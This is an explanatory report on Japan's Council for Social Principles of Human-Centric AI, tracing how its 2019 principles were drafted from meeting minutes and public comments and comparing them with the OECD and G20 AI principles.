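# Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and Its 2019 Principles

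## What was the Council, and who sat on it?

The Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI was a panel of 25 experts who advised the Japanese government on how society should prepare for artificial intelligence. Osamu Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. A council of ministers adopted its main product, the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, as government policy on 29 March 2019. Within three months the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the G20 had agreed their own AI principles.

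Two bodies with nearly the same name produced the principles. A Review Council met eight times between 8 May and 13 December 2018 and wrote the draft. On 15 February 2019 the government set up the Council itself, which finished the text.

The finished document, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), is fourteen pages long in English. It contains three values, seven principles and a vision of an "AI-Ready society", in which people, firms and institutions have changed enough to use AI safely and benefit from it. The principles are meant primarily for society at large, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", and only secondarily for the people who build AI.

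The document draws on Society 5.0, the government's name for the future society that Japan aims for as the successor to the information society (Society 4.0). The Cabinet Office defines it as a sustainable, human-centric society that uses AI, robotics and networked devices to create new value, and in which a wide range of people can pursue their own well-being while respecting that of others. The government hopes that the same technology will both revive the economy and ease the effects of an ageing population, labour shortages and rural depopulation. At the eighth meeting, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka warned that people abroad would probably not know the term, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). The final text explains it in a footnote.

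The Social Principles are also an example of soft law, meaning rules and guidance that carry no legal penalty. On 27 November 2018, however, the Nikkei newspaper suggested on its front page that the principles would hold companies accountable for their AI and that legislation would follow. After worried enquiries came in, Sudo opened the next meeting by saying that neither the government nor the chair had any such plan. Sudo said the approach was the OECD's, which was non-binding and built on sharing good practice. Later in the meeting, Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether the text resembled a constitution, a law or a mere guideline, and whether anyone could be punished for breaking it. Sudo answered that it was a non-binding statement of ideals that others should use to write guidelines.

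At the first meeting, Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, questioned whether avoiding legislation was the safe choice. He argued that if something goes wrong with an unregulated technology, a frightened public may accept very strict rules overnight, and loosening them afterwards takes years. He cited Japan's regulation of drones as an example. On this view, modest legislation in advance protects innovation better than no legislation.

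### Earlier Japanese work

At the Review Council's first meeting, officials and members presented a series of earlier projects that it could build on, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018).

The Cabinet Office had run an advisory board on AI and human society, which met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. Its report grouped the issues under ethical, legal, economic, educational, social and research headings. These included AI that manipulates people's feelings or beliefs without their knowledge, liability for accidents, rights in works that AI creates, and the gap between people who can use the technology and those who cannot. The report identified issues but did not set out principles. The board intended it as source material for ministries and the OECD.

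The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) took eight draft principles to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in 2016. In July 2017 it published draft guidelines for AI development with nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. MIC described the guidelines as non-binding soft law for other countries to share. The guidelines were for developers, and by May 2018 the ministry was working on a companion set for users and providers of data.

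The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main scholarly association in the field, formed an ethics committee in 2014 and issued guidelines for researchers in February 2017. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the committee, told the first meeting that the guidelines said fairly obvious things, such as that researchers should develop AI for the happiness of humanity and act conscientiously. The last article, which is less obvious, requires AI itself to follow the guidelines. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo, called this requirement extremely demanding. He added that existing technology could not deliver several of the things MIC asked for either, such as explainable and controllable systems.

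The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was finishing guidance on contracts for data and AI. The guidance gave companies several options for dividing the rights to a jointly developed model. Keidanren, the federation of large Japanese companies, had just started a task force on how firms should use AI.

So developers, researchers and companies each had guidance, either finished or in progress, but Japan lacked a set of principles for the rest of society, including the legislature, the ministries and the schools.

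### The mandate and the quarrel over winning

The Review Council's operating rules gave it one task, which was to draw up principles for a human-centric AI society as a contribution to international talks such as those of the G7 and the OECD. Members were to consider the texts by the MIC, Keidanren and scholars, and could ask foreign companies for their views. Senior officials from the Cabinet Office and five ministries jointly convened the Review Council under the existing Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. That council's chair, Yuichiro Anzai, named Sudo as chair, and Sudo named Hiroaki Kitano as vice-chair. Kitano was president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led the Keidanren task force.

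The Council's name drew on the vision of "human-centric AI" that G7 ministers had endorsed in September 2017. Two members immediately objected to the Japanese title. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thought "AI society" sounded like a society of AIs. Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, found "human-centric" redundant because artificial things are by definition made by humans. Sudo kept the title because the expression was familiar in Europe and America.

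Members disagreed more deeply about what the principles were for. Matsuo told the meeting that none of this meant much unless Japan won in industry, and that it was perhaps losing already. Matsuo had read that day that self-driving cars would start running in Texas in July, and a month earlier there had been news of a medical device that could diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor's judgement. Kitano agreed, and compared Japan to a football team five goals down in an away match. Kitano argued that publishing ethical guidelines would achieve little if Japanese firms ended up on American or Chinese platforms and had to accept the platforms' ways of doing things. Kitano also expected little from international bodies alone, saying that the OECD never came up in discussions with companies such as Google and Amazon, which made their own rules and worried about China.

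Several company representatives said the same. But Yusuke Doi of Preferred Networks, a deep-learning firm, said that Japan was not behind at all if one thought of AI as something added to existing technology.

Hori thought that because the principles were meant for an international audience, the meeting had little need to discuss whether Japan was winning or losing, and would do better to ask what humanity as a whole should be thinking about. Hori also doubted that there was a single desirable society to aim for, and suggested that discussing many possible ones might reveal ways of succeeding that differed from those of Google or Amazon.

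Ohya argued that industrial policy needed results, but that no other government would listen to a proposal whose stated purpose was to help Japanese industry. He said Japan therefore had to speak in fine-sounding general terms internationally and find principles that also worked in its favour. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi similarly thought the principles should be simple enough for the United States and China to accept. He also thought they should leave Japan better off than it would be without them, although nobody could say so openly.

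The published text includes a principle of fair competition under which no dominant country or company may collect data unfairly. The principle names no country or company and is general enough for any government to sign, but it brings to mind the firms that Kitano listed in the May 2018 discussion.

### From draft to government policy

Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, closed the first meeting by complaining that Japanese society was slow and could not make decisions, and he asked the members to finish quickly. They kept to the timetable. After discussions through the summer and autumn, individual members took on parts of the text. Hori and Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on technology policy, drafted the passage on governance. Fukuoka worked on fair competition. Ohya and Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN contributed to the privacy principle, and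 Nakagawa wrote on education with Hinae Niori, who ran a small company called manma. The text was still changing on the morning of the eighth meeting, when Sudo received new wording on innovation at three o'clock and replied by about six.

The minutes of these meetings are public, which is unusual luck for anyone who wants to know how a government text came about. M. Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision...*, applied quantitative text analysis to all eight sets in order to trace the topics of each session. (Hiroshi Maruyama, who sat on the panel, is a different person.)

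At the eighth meeting, Sudo also announced that the panel would move under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. The reason was that the principles were to form part of the government's new AI strategy. The panel would otherwise have reported to a council on research strategy. The secretariat later explained that the move allowed the panel's text to become the unified position of the whole government. Sudo added at the meeting that the move would make the panel's powers and responsibilities clear, and nobody objected.

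Public comment was open from 15 January to 14 February 2019, and eight individuals and ten organisations submitted 115 comments. On 15 February, the government's AI Strategy Expert Meeting, which sits between the experts and the ministers, formally created the new Council.

That Council met on 28 February to go through the comments. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), show that Sudo was absent and Kitano chaired. After two hours several passages were still open, so the members entrusted the final version to Sudo and Kitano, with comments by e-mail until about 7 March. The published minutes therefore do not record the last choices of wording. Ministers adopted the final version on 29 March.

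### The members

The Cabinet Office printed the list of February 2019 at the back of the Social Principles. Sorted by the post that stands first beside each name, it looks like this:

| Sector | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 11 | Kitano (Keidanren, Sony), Iwamoto (NTT Data), Urakawa (Sompo Japan), Kanai (Araya), Takahara (Toyota), Takeda (Hitachi), Naganuma (NEC), Niori (manma), Matsuo (Japan Deep Learning Association), Hiroshi Maruyama (Preferred Networks), Yamakawa (Dwango) |
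| Universities | 7 | Sudo, Ema, Kuniyoshi and Hori (Tokyo), Ataka and Ohya (Keio), Hirano (Chuo) |
| Public research bodies | 4 | Kidawara (communications technology), Sekiguchi (industrial science), Nakagawa (RIKEN), Higuchi (statistics) |
| Legal practice | 1 | Fukuoka |
| Medicine | 1 | Hatori |
| Civil society | 1 | Kondo |

Business was the largest group, and the table slightly understates its size because Ataka held his Yahoo Japan post alongside a chair at Keio. The overlap with Keidanren mattered more than the number of business members. Kitano remarked in February 2019 that many people sat on both the Council and the Keidanren task force, and they seem to have brought at least one central idea with them. At the first meeting, Kitano described an "AI-Ready" Japan as the direction of Keidanren's own discussions, and Ataka proposed extending it to an "AI-Ready" planet. By December the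 secretariat had made the phrase the draft's central vision.

Noriko Kondo told that December meeting that the phrase was very hard to understand. Kondo ran a volunteer group that helps elderly and disabled people use technology, and was the only member from civil society. The final text has a footnote on the phrase too.

No trade union had a seat on the Council, although members spent part of a meeting discussing what would happen to factory workers, bank clerks and truck drivers. Consumer organisations, human rights groups and the American companies that often came up in discussion had no seats either. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, sent only an observer. The Council was therefore well placed to judge what industry could do, but less so to know what people affected by AI would want from the state.

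Throughout, Sudo also chaired MIC's own AI council, which had produced the nine development principles. The two bodies worked in parallel. According to the ministry's list of meetings, *開催経緯* (2019), MIC's council met on 30 October 2018, between the sixth and seventh meetings of the Review Council, and its new panel on AI governance started a month later. Sudo's dual role made it easier to keep the two sets of principles consistent, and it meant that one person steered both of the government's main efforts on the subject.

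Sudo and another member, Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, represented Japan in AIGO, the expert group that prepared the OECD's principles. The Cabinet Office's meeting summary, *第８回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), shows that by April 2024 Matsuo was chairing the government's AI Strategy Council and that Kitano and Ema were members.

The Council resumed after its February 2019 meeting, which Kitano had called the last "for now". One version of the Cabinet Office's founding decision, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」の設置について* (2019), has a member list revised on 24 December 2020, by which time the head of IBM's Tokyo research laboratory had joined. Sudo and Kitano still held their positions when the Council discussed AI governance on 21 December 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's summary, *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心の AI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022).

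## What do the principles say, and how was the wording settled?

The Social Principles have four layers. The first consists of three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The second is the vision of an AI-Ready society, with five areas in which Japan has to change. The third contains the seven social principles. The last is two short paragraphs that call on developers and businesses to write their own principles and keep to them.

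The call to developers is short because members thought others had already worked on principles for developers. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the seventh meeting, on 6 November 2018, Hirano said MIC's council had already spent a year or two on such principles, and Kitano saw no point in repeating the work. The draft that members discussed on 13 December still listed six examples of developer principles, but the Review Council's *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*, published at the end of that month, lists none.

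Organisations sent 92 of the 115 public comments that followed. Most of these organisations broadly supported the principles but wanted changes. They included Intel, Salesforce, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, the software industry group BSA, and JEITA, which represents Japanese electronics makers. The secretariat, staffed by Cabinet Office officials, drafted amendments based on many of the comments. In February 2019 the members rejected many of these amendments.

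### The definition of AI

The Social Principles do not strictly define AI. They apply to "highly complex information systems in general", which includes much software that most people would not call AI.

Hiroshi Maruyama's firm, Preferred Networks, had raised the problem before the first meeting. Its *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) explains that researchers use "AI" for whatever is at the frontier of computing at the time. Symbol processing, search and parsing were all once called AI and are now ordinary software. The firm asked members to specify which systems they meant in each discussion, because what they discussed would change with the system.

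The Cabinet Office's minutes show that the secretariat's October outline, which drew on later comments by Maruyama, instead treated AI broadly as advanced information systems. In December Kitano defended this approach, arguing that AI is usually one part of a larger system and that a narrow definition would start fruitless arguments about whether a given product counted. Maruyama also warned against tying AI to data, since AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, had not needed any.

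Many commenters found the definition of AI too broad. In February Urakawa suggested borrowing from the European Commission's expert group, which described AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting on it. The members did not decide that day. The final Japanese text, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), keeps the broad wording but moves the explanation from a footnote into the introduction. It adds the argument that the European definition depends on the word "intelligent", which is open to interpretation.

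This breadth does little harm in a statement of ideals, and it prevents a company from escaping the principles by calling its product ordinary software. It would be a serious defect in a law, because the law would then cover almost any bank's or hospital's computer system.

### The three values

The October outline listed five values: diversity, productivity, creativity, sustainability and safety. In November the secretariat replaced them with the current three. It added dignity partly because the idea comes up often at the United Nations.

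Dignity means that people should use AI as a tool without becoming overly dependent on it, and that nobody should use it to control human behaviour. An earlier version warned against any dependence on AI, but Nakagawa asked for the word "excessively" because people could hardly avoid depending on it. Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being, and that society creates new value by embracing them, a point Ataka had asked for. Sustainability means using AI to reduce social disparities and deal with problems such as climate change.

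Kondo asked in November whether the text could include a message about a peaceful society without war. Sudo replied that China and France had both written military use into their AI plans. Ataka thought that a statement against military use would only restrict Japan, and that diplomacy and physical deterrence mattered more. Kondo said that this was a very male way of thinking. Sudo then warned that it was risky to take something to the G20 that countries could not agree on. Kitano added that some experts thought AI weapons would be more accurate and so harm fewer civilians, and that this was hard to refute. Kitano also said that disarmament talks were a better place for the subject.

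The English text does not mention weapons. The October outline had included a pledge not to develop AI that harms people, but the published draft did not contain it. The final Japanese text addresses the issue only in a footnote, which the English version lacks. The footnote lists lethal autonomous weapons among the concerns on which the European experts had not reached agreement, and calls them a subject for Japan to consider as necessary.

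### The AI-Ready society

The five areas of change are people, social systems, industry, innovation and governance:

- People should understand AI's strengths and weaknesses, including three kinds of bias in data: statistical bias, bias from social conditions, and bias that malicious users introduce.
- Social systems such as health care, finance and transport need flexible designs and a shared data infrastructure.
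- Industry needs flexible working conditions and more investment in start-ups.
- Innovation requires data that AI can analyse, and participation by universities, companies and the public.
- Governance means that all these groups, including people who struggle to make themselves heard, keep the rules up to date together.

Intel asked for a sentence stating that the five areas matter equally, and the final text includes one. Salesforce and BSA suggested that the government consider appointing an officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. The secretariat noted the idea for future policy but did not change the text.

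Kondo found the phrase "AI-Ready" hard to understand, and Sudo replied that it had come from the secretariat. But Keidanren was already using it, and published its own AI strategy under the same slogan on 19 February 2019. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the February meeting record Kitano's account of the strategy, which sorts companies into five levels. A company at level 1 does not understand AI and leaves its systems entirely to contractors. At level 3, AI is part of the business strategy and data flow through the company in real time. At level 5, everyone in the company understands mathematics, data and AI.

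The Social Principles extend the same programme to the whole country. Everyone should learn enough to use AI at work and at home, companies should plan on the basis that they will use it, and all information should be digitised so that AI can analyse it. In a footnote, the Social Principles call the result "a society adapted to the use of AI". This fits awkwardly with the term "human-centric" in the title, which seems to require AI to adapt to people.

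The passage on work is similarly optimistic. The December draft described AI as freeing people from simple and heavy labour. Kitano objected that some people live by such work and are good at it. Ohya suggested "unwanted" labour, but Kitano replied that the jobs would disappear whether people wanted them or not. Nakagawa proposed cutting the phrase, and the published version expresses only the hope that many people can do creative and productive work. Hatori had also asked for a line on the need to create new jobs. The published version calls for retraining opportunities for adults but does not discuss people who lose their jobs to AI.

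### The human-centric principle

The seven principles in the October outline were rather different from the final ones. They did not include fair competition or innovation, and the secretariat was still asking what to do about fairness, accountability and transparency. One principle was that public authorities should not interfere too much. It was gone by November, although the privacy principle still covers the government's use of AI.

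Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe fundamental human rights. Members disagreed over which rights these were. The secretariat's first version listed a few, such as freedom and equality. Hori thought a list would imply that AI could violate any right left off it, and referred to the constitution instead, to which Sudo added "of Japan". According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Kitano objected at the December meeting that ideas of human rights might expand while the Japanese constitution was almost impossible to change.

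Ohya offered two solutions. The text could refer to "the constitution and international norms". Readers would then think of their own country's constitution, and treaties would supply a common standard. Treaties would also cover privacy, which the Japanese constitution does not list. Alternatively, the text could refer only to "fundamental human rights". Fewer people would object to that wording, but a government could claim that preserving national unity was a human right. Fukuoka preferred to leave constitutions out because a totalitarian one might not protect freedom of religion.

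The published draft and the final text both refer to the constitution and international norms. Including international norms partly addresses Fukuoka's worry, but the English translation capitalizes "the Constitution", which could easily make foreign readers think of Japan's.

Members also argued about who should make decisions. The November outline required people to judge for themselves whatever an AI system proposed. Kitano pointed out that a passenger in a self-driving car cannot approve every turn of the wheel. Where AI makes better decisions than people, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting avoidable harm. Ohya explained that the law could either make AI a legal person, which would be pointless unless the AI had assets to pay damages, or treat the choice to use AI as the human decision. Maruyama found wording for the second approach. The final text requires people to decide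 for themselves how to use AI, and it divides responsibility for the results among those who develop, supply and use it. All of them should also make systems easy to use, so that nobody is left behind.

JEITA reopened the question of human intervention in the public comments, asking that people be able to step in where appropriate, depending on the technology's maturity and its effect on society. The secretariat proposed a line about designing systems so that a person can intervene, and compared it with the stop button in the European draft. Hori replied that in research on avoiding aircraft collisions, AI usually did better than humans. Kitano argued that once a system's quality had been proven, human intervention would reduce that quality and could lead to deaths. The members deleted the line.

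The members' argument works for proven systems, but JEITA was also concerned about immature technology, which their examples did not address. Kitano briefly raised a separate point about systems that allow intervention in some situations, but nobody took it up.

### Education and literacy

The second principle sets different requirements for different groups. Policymakers and managers need an accurate understanding of AI and the ethics to use it properly. Users need a general understanding. Developers need to know some social science and ethics as well as the technology. In December, Maruyama had asked for higher standards for policymakers and broader learning for developers.

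Under the education principle, everyone should have the chance to learn, from early childhood to old age, and be able to acquire the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. Companies and citizens should help so that the burden does not fall on schools alone. After the public comments, the council members added security and the limits of AI technology to what people should learn. They rejected a line about not trusting automated decisions too much because they thought teaching the limits of AI covered it.

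### Privacy

The privacy principle requires everyone who handles personal data to protect it according to how important and sensitive it is. Medical history and criminal records need strong protection, while facts that are already partly public need less.

The December draft required any AI system that used personal data to ensure that the data were accurate and legitimate, and to let the person concerned be substantially involved. Fukuoka thought this went too far. If it applied to targeted advertising, for example, advertisers might have to involve everyone whose data they used. Fukuoka argued that even the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, went no further than giving people a right to object to automated decisions.

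Ohya, who had helped write the passage, made the same comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, that the drafters had meant something much weaker than the GDPR. The draft required "involvement", which is less than control or consent, and its footnotes allowed groups to act together and representatives to act for people such as babies. Kitano replied that nobody reads footnotes and that the main text would circulate without them. Urakawa, a director at the insurer Sompo Japan, added that the company already planned to treat data as its customers' property and let them opt in or out.

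The published draft limits the requirement to the parts of the data that concern privacy, as Nakagawa had suggested, and changes "must" to "should". It also omits the footnotes, so the final text does not explain what substantial involvement means, and both Fukuoka's reading and Ohya's remain possible. After the public comments, the members added that not all AI increases the risks to personal data.

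### Security and fair competition

The security principle applies to society as a whole. It calls for research into the risks of AI and warns against relying on one or a few AI systems. The draft said that AI could not always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. One commenter found this too absolute, and the secretariat softened it. Higuchi, a statistician, objected that the sentence was meant to stop people from using AI for tasks beyond its abilities, and the members restored the original wording.

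The principle of fair competition is about powerful countries and companies. Its reference to national sovereignty came from Kitano. He told the November meeting that large grain traders had once had satellite data on harvests in Africa and South America that the countries themselves lacked, and had used it to buy crops cheaply. He feared that AI could put a country's main industries at a similar disadvantage. Hori was glad that the text contained what he called a subtle message to China.

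The public comments led to one small change here. The draft condemned abuses that arose "through" the concentration of AI resources. The final text forbids them "even if" resources are concentrated, so it no longer implies that concentration leads to abuse.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency

The December draft required the data behind an AI system to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa said most companies would then be unable to build such a system. If an employer gave its staff health sensors, for example, some people would not wear them and the sensors would miss some readings. Kidawara, whose institute develops speech recognition, asked whether it would have to cover every dialect. He suggested requiring fairness within a system's intended purpose.

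The final text therefore requires that people be treated fairly, without unjustified discrimination, "under AI's design concept". The phrase is hard to understand without knowing about the dialects. It could also allow designers to exclude a group simply by defining their system's purpose narrowly.

The same draft required explanations of how an AI system worked. At the start of that meeting, Sudo had denied the Nikkei's report of binding rules and said a Mainichi newspaper headline about using AI rather than regulating it was closer to the truth. Fukuoka thought the Nikkei article showed that people would read the principles as duties, so the wording on accountability needed great care. That month, Fukuoka's firm devoted an issue of its newsletter, Nishimura & Asahi's *ロボット/AI ニューズレター* (2018), to the seven principles.

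Part of the trouble was translation, because the usual Japanese word for accountability means "duty to explain", which suggests that companies must explain what happens inside the machine. Nakagawa doubted that anyone could explain this in a way people would understand, and thought the requirement would hold back development. Kitano remarked that 99% of people would not understand an explanation of their smartphones either. Ohya proposed that companies instead explain how they make sure the results are sound.

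The members adopted this solution, under which companies should explain that they are using AI, how they obtain and use the data, and what they do to ensure appropriate results. A person harmed by a decision may therefore learn how the company checks its system without learning why the system decided as it did. Fujitsu and BSA still found the passage too prescriptive. The members added wording that let explanations depend on the use as well as the situation, but kept the Japanese for "must". The English translation uses the weaker "should".

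In one comment, an unnamed company argued that a system that recommends novels does not need to be as accurate as one that predicts who will default on a loan.

A lender that uses such a predictor holds sensitive financial data, and a mistake could cause someone to lose a home. Under the privacy principle, the lender should make sure the data are accurate and let applicants be involved, perhaps by correcting a false record. It should also tell them that it uses AI, where the data come from and how it checks the results, and it must not discriminate unfairly. It may still automate its decisions, as long as people have chosen to use the system that way and take responsibility for the outcome.

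A bookshop has less to do because a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. A short notice that software chooses titles based on past purchases would probably be enough. But the privacy principle also warns that AI can infer people's politics from their behaviour, and the books someone buys are good evidence of their politics. If the shop drew such conclusions, it would need to take much more care. The principles do not require a particular level of accuracy from either business or name anyone to check it, so each has to judge for itself.

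### Innovation

The last principle calls for cooperation across borders and between universities, companies and government. It also calls for better methods of testing AI and for shared computing resources. After the public comments, the members added research on the ethics and economics of AI.

The members were more careful about data. One commenter wanted data to move freely between countries, and the secretariat proposed saying that data should "circulate" across borders. Nakagawa warned that Japanese law did not allow companies to send personal data freely to countries with weaker protection. The final text calls for effective use of data across borders, provided that privacy and security are assured. The members also had doubts about a promise to open up government data, because Kitano noticed that it did not limit which data would be opened. They had not discussed trade secrets enough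 to add a proposed line protecting them. The final text includes neither the promise nor the line on trade secrets.

Under the principle's final point, the government must reform regulations that impede AI. Although the seven principles are mainly for the state, no other point names the government as responsible for acting.

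## Did the principles shape those of the OECD and the G20?

In the conclusion of the Cabinet Office's English text, the government says Japan should share the Social Principles with other countries and lead the international discussion. Japan was well placed to try because it had raised the subject at the G7 in 2016, Sudo and Hirano were members of the OECD's expert group, and Japan was to chair the G20 in 2019.

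Japan was promoting AI principles through the G7 before the Review Council was set up in May 2018. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the Council's first meeting, officials regarded the principles for AI developers that MIC took to the G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016 as the start of the international debate. MIC later presented its 2017 draft guidelines to G7 ministers and at an OECD conference. By November 2017, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy was already working towards a formal recommendation on AI, for 2019 or later. So if Japan influenced the OECD's decision to write principles, it did so through MIC.

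In the same month, the OECD committee agreed to form AIGO. The OECD's list of the group's members has 55 names. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired the group, whose members came from governments, the European Commission, companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, trade unions and privacy groups. Kentaro Kotsuki, the MIC official who had presented the ministry's guidelines to the Review Council, appears among the additional contributors. AIGO had subgroups on the definition of AI and on the life cycle of AI systems, with moderators from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. Japan therefore took part in the group but did not lead it or either of these subgroups.

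AIGO first met in Paris on 24–25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* dates the fourth and last meeting, in Dubai, to 7–9 February 2019. The later OECD dates below come from the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

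| Date | Japan | OECD and G20 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Review Council first meets | OECD committee agrees to form AIGO |
| 24–25 September 2018 | | AIGO meets in Paris |
| 12 November 2018 | | AIGO meets in Paris again |
| December 2018 | Review Council discusses and publishes its draft | |
| January 2019 | Public comment opens | AIGO meets at MIT, near Boston |
| 7–9 February 2019 | | AIGO finishes its work in Dubai |
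| 28 February 2019 | Council goes through the comments | |
| 14–15 March 2019 | | OECD committee approves the draft Recommendation |
| 29 March 2019 | Ministers adopt the Social Principles | |
| 22 May 2019 | | OECD adopts the Recommendation |
| 8–9 June 2019 | | G20 ministers meet in Tsukuba |
| Late June 2019 | | G20 leaders welcome the G20 AI Principles in Osaka |

The OECD committee approved its draft two weeks before Japanese ministers adopted the Social Principles, and AIGO had finished its work before Japan's public comment period closed. The final Japanese text therefore came too late to influence the OECD's draft. Only the December draft, and whatever Sudo and Hirano told the group in person, could have influenced it.

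### Whose wording did the G20 use?

The G20 used the OECD's wording. The G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), from the ministers' meeting in Tsukuba, describes its AI principles as "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". The five principles have the OECD's headings, including "human-centered values and fairness". The digital part of the statement mentions Society 5.0 as Japan's version of a "human-centered future society" that all the ministers hoped for, but it does not mention the Social Principles or the AI-Ready society.

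In the ministers' annex, the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles but only "takes note of" its five recommendations to governments.

The OECD's text was a sensible choice for Japan, which needed agreement as the G20's host. The OECD's 36 members had signed it along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). These signatories included thirteen of the nineteen countries in the G20, so Japan had to persuade only the other six, among them China, India and Russia. If Japan had proposed its Social Principles instead, it would have started with no other country's agreement. Japan's main contribution to the G20 principles was probably the diplomatic work of securing agreement.

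### How the two texts compare

The OECD's five principles are for everyone involved with AI, especially those who build and run it, and its five recommendations are for governments. The table uses the 2019 wording, which the OECD left unchanged in November 2023 when it updated the definition of an AI system.

| Japanese principle | Closest OECD passage | Only in Japan's text | Only in the OECD's text |
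|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Human-centred values | Warnings against over-dependence on AI and manipulation | Rule of law, democratic values, labour rights, "capacity for human determination" |
| Education and literacy | Recommendation on skills and jobs | Basics of AI, mathematics and data science for everyone; accurate knowledge for policymakers | Support for workers who lose their jobs |
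| Privacy | Brief mentions among values and risks | People's involvement in managing their own data | No additional requirement |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety | Not relying on one or a few AI systems | Traceable data and decisions; risk management at every stage |
| Fair competition | Recommendation to encourage competition | Limits on dominant countries and companies | No additional requirement |
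| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Principles on fairness, transparency and accountability | Open dialogue about the use of AI | A way to challenge decisions |
| Innovation | Recommendations on research, data and regulation | Movement of staff between universities and companies | Controlled settings for testing; international technical standards |

The Social Principles and the OECD's principles share most general values, and neither text is binding. They differ more in the practices they recommend. If a lender's software rejects a loan application, for example, the Social Principles call for the lender to explain how it uses and checks the system. Under the OECD's principles, the applicant should also be able to challenge the decision, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

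The two groups also differed on human intervention. The OECD asks for safeguards, such as the capacity for human determination, where appropriate to the context. The Council had deleted a similar line about two weeks before the OECD committee approved its text.

On jobs, the OECD wants governments to help displaced workers and to share the benefits of AI fairly, while the Social Principles offer mainly education and retraining. This may be partly because AIGO had two members from trade union organisations and the Council had none.

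Fair competition is the most distinctively Japanese principle. The OECD Recommendation has no equivalent to its passage on dominant countries that collect data unfairly or infringe another country's sovereignty. The United States would probably have resisted one. According to Sudo, it showed little enthusiasm for the Recommendation at AIGO's first meeting and became cooperative only at the second.

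Japan gave education and innovation their own principles, whereas the OECD dealt with them mainly in its recommendations to governments. As a result, the G20 meeting hosted by Japan only took note of those recommendations, a weaker endorsement than it gave the rest of the OECD text.

The OECD also defined AI, which the Council had declined to do. Sudo told the Review Council in December that OECD staff had presented a long list of definitions and that agreement had seemed unlikely. AIGO nevertheless reached a "common understanding" of what an AI system is, according to the OECD's summary of its work.

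The OECD also planned more follow-up. Its committee had to report on practical guidance by the end of 2019 and, within five years, on how countries were applying the Recommendation. The Social Principles are open to revision but set no date for it, although one commenter had asked for one.

### Did Japan influence the OECD?

Japanese officials thought Japan was contributing to the OECD's work. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat told members on 28 February 2019 that Sudo and Hirano were giving AIGO "input" on Japan's principles. In December 2018, Sudo had reported that OECD staff and the participating countries thought highly of Japan. When Sudo described the Review Council's work, an AIGO member from MIT called it "excellent", according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

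Hori had just come back from a G7 conference in Montreal with a similar impression. Canadian and European participants knew what Japan was doing and had read MIC's reports. An adviser to Canada's innovation minister also spent half an hour asking Hori and an MIC official about an international AI panel that Canada and France were planning.

These minutes show that people abroad were paying attention to Japan. But nobody in them identifies a passage in the OECD's draft that came from the Social Principles. Sudo passed on the praise while encouraging members to finish their own text, and the reports that Hori mentioned were MIC's, not the Review Council's.

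In its own accounts, the OECD credits AIGO, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy and other OECD bodies. The preamble to the Recommendation refers to work in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora" but names no country's principles. This omission is weak evidence against Japanese influence, since an organisation of 36 governments has good reason not to single one out.

The wording is better evidence. The Recommendation contains neither the limits on dominant countries nor the warning against relying on a few AI systems that appear in the Social Principles. One would expect to find some of these more unusual ideas if the Social Principles had shaped it. The ideas the two texts share were already widespread. G7 ministers had endorsed "human-centric AI" in 2017, and Kitano told the Review Council's first meeting that fair, transparent and accountable AI was a theme of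 the Partnership on AI, whose founders included Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft.

Sudo and Hirano helped write the OECD's principles, as two of the group's 55 members, and may have affected the wording in ways that left no public record. But there is no good evidence that the Social Principles shaped the OECD's. The case that MIC's earlier work had an influence is stronger, because that work helped start the G7 discussion that produced the language of human-centric AI.

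### What Japan took from the international debate

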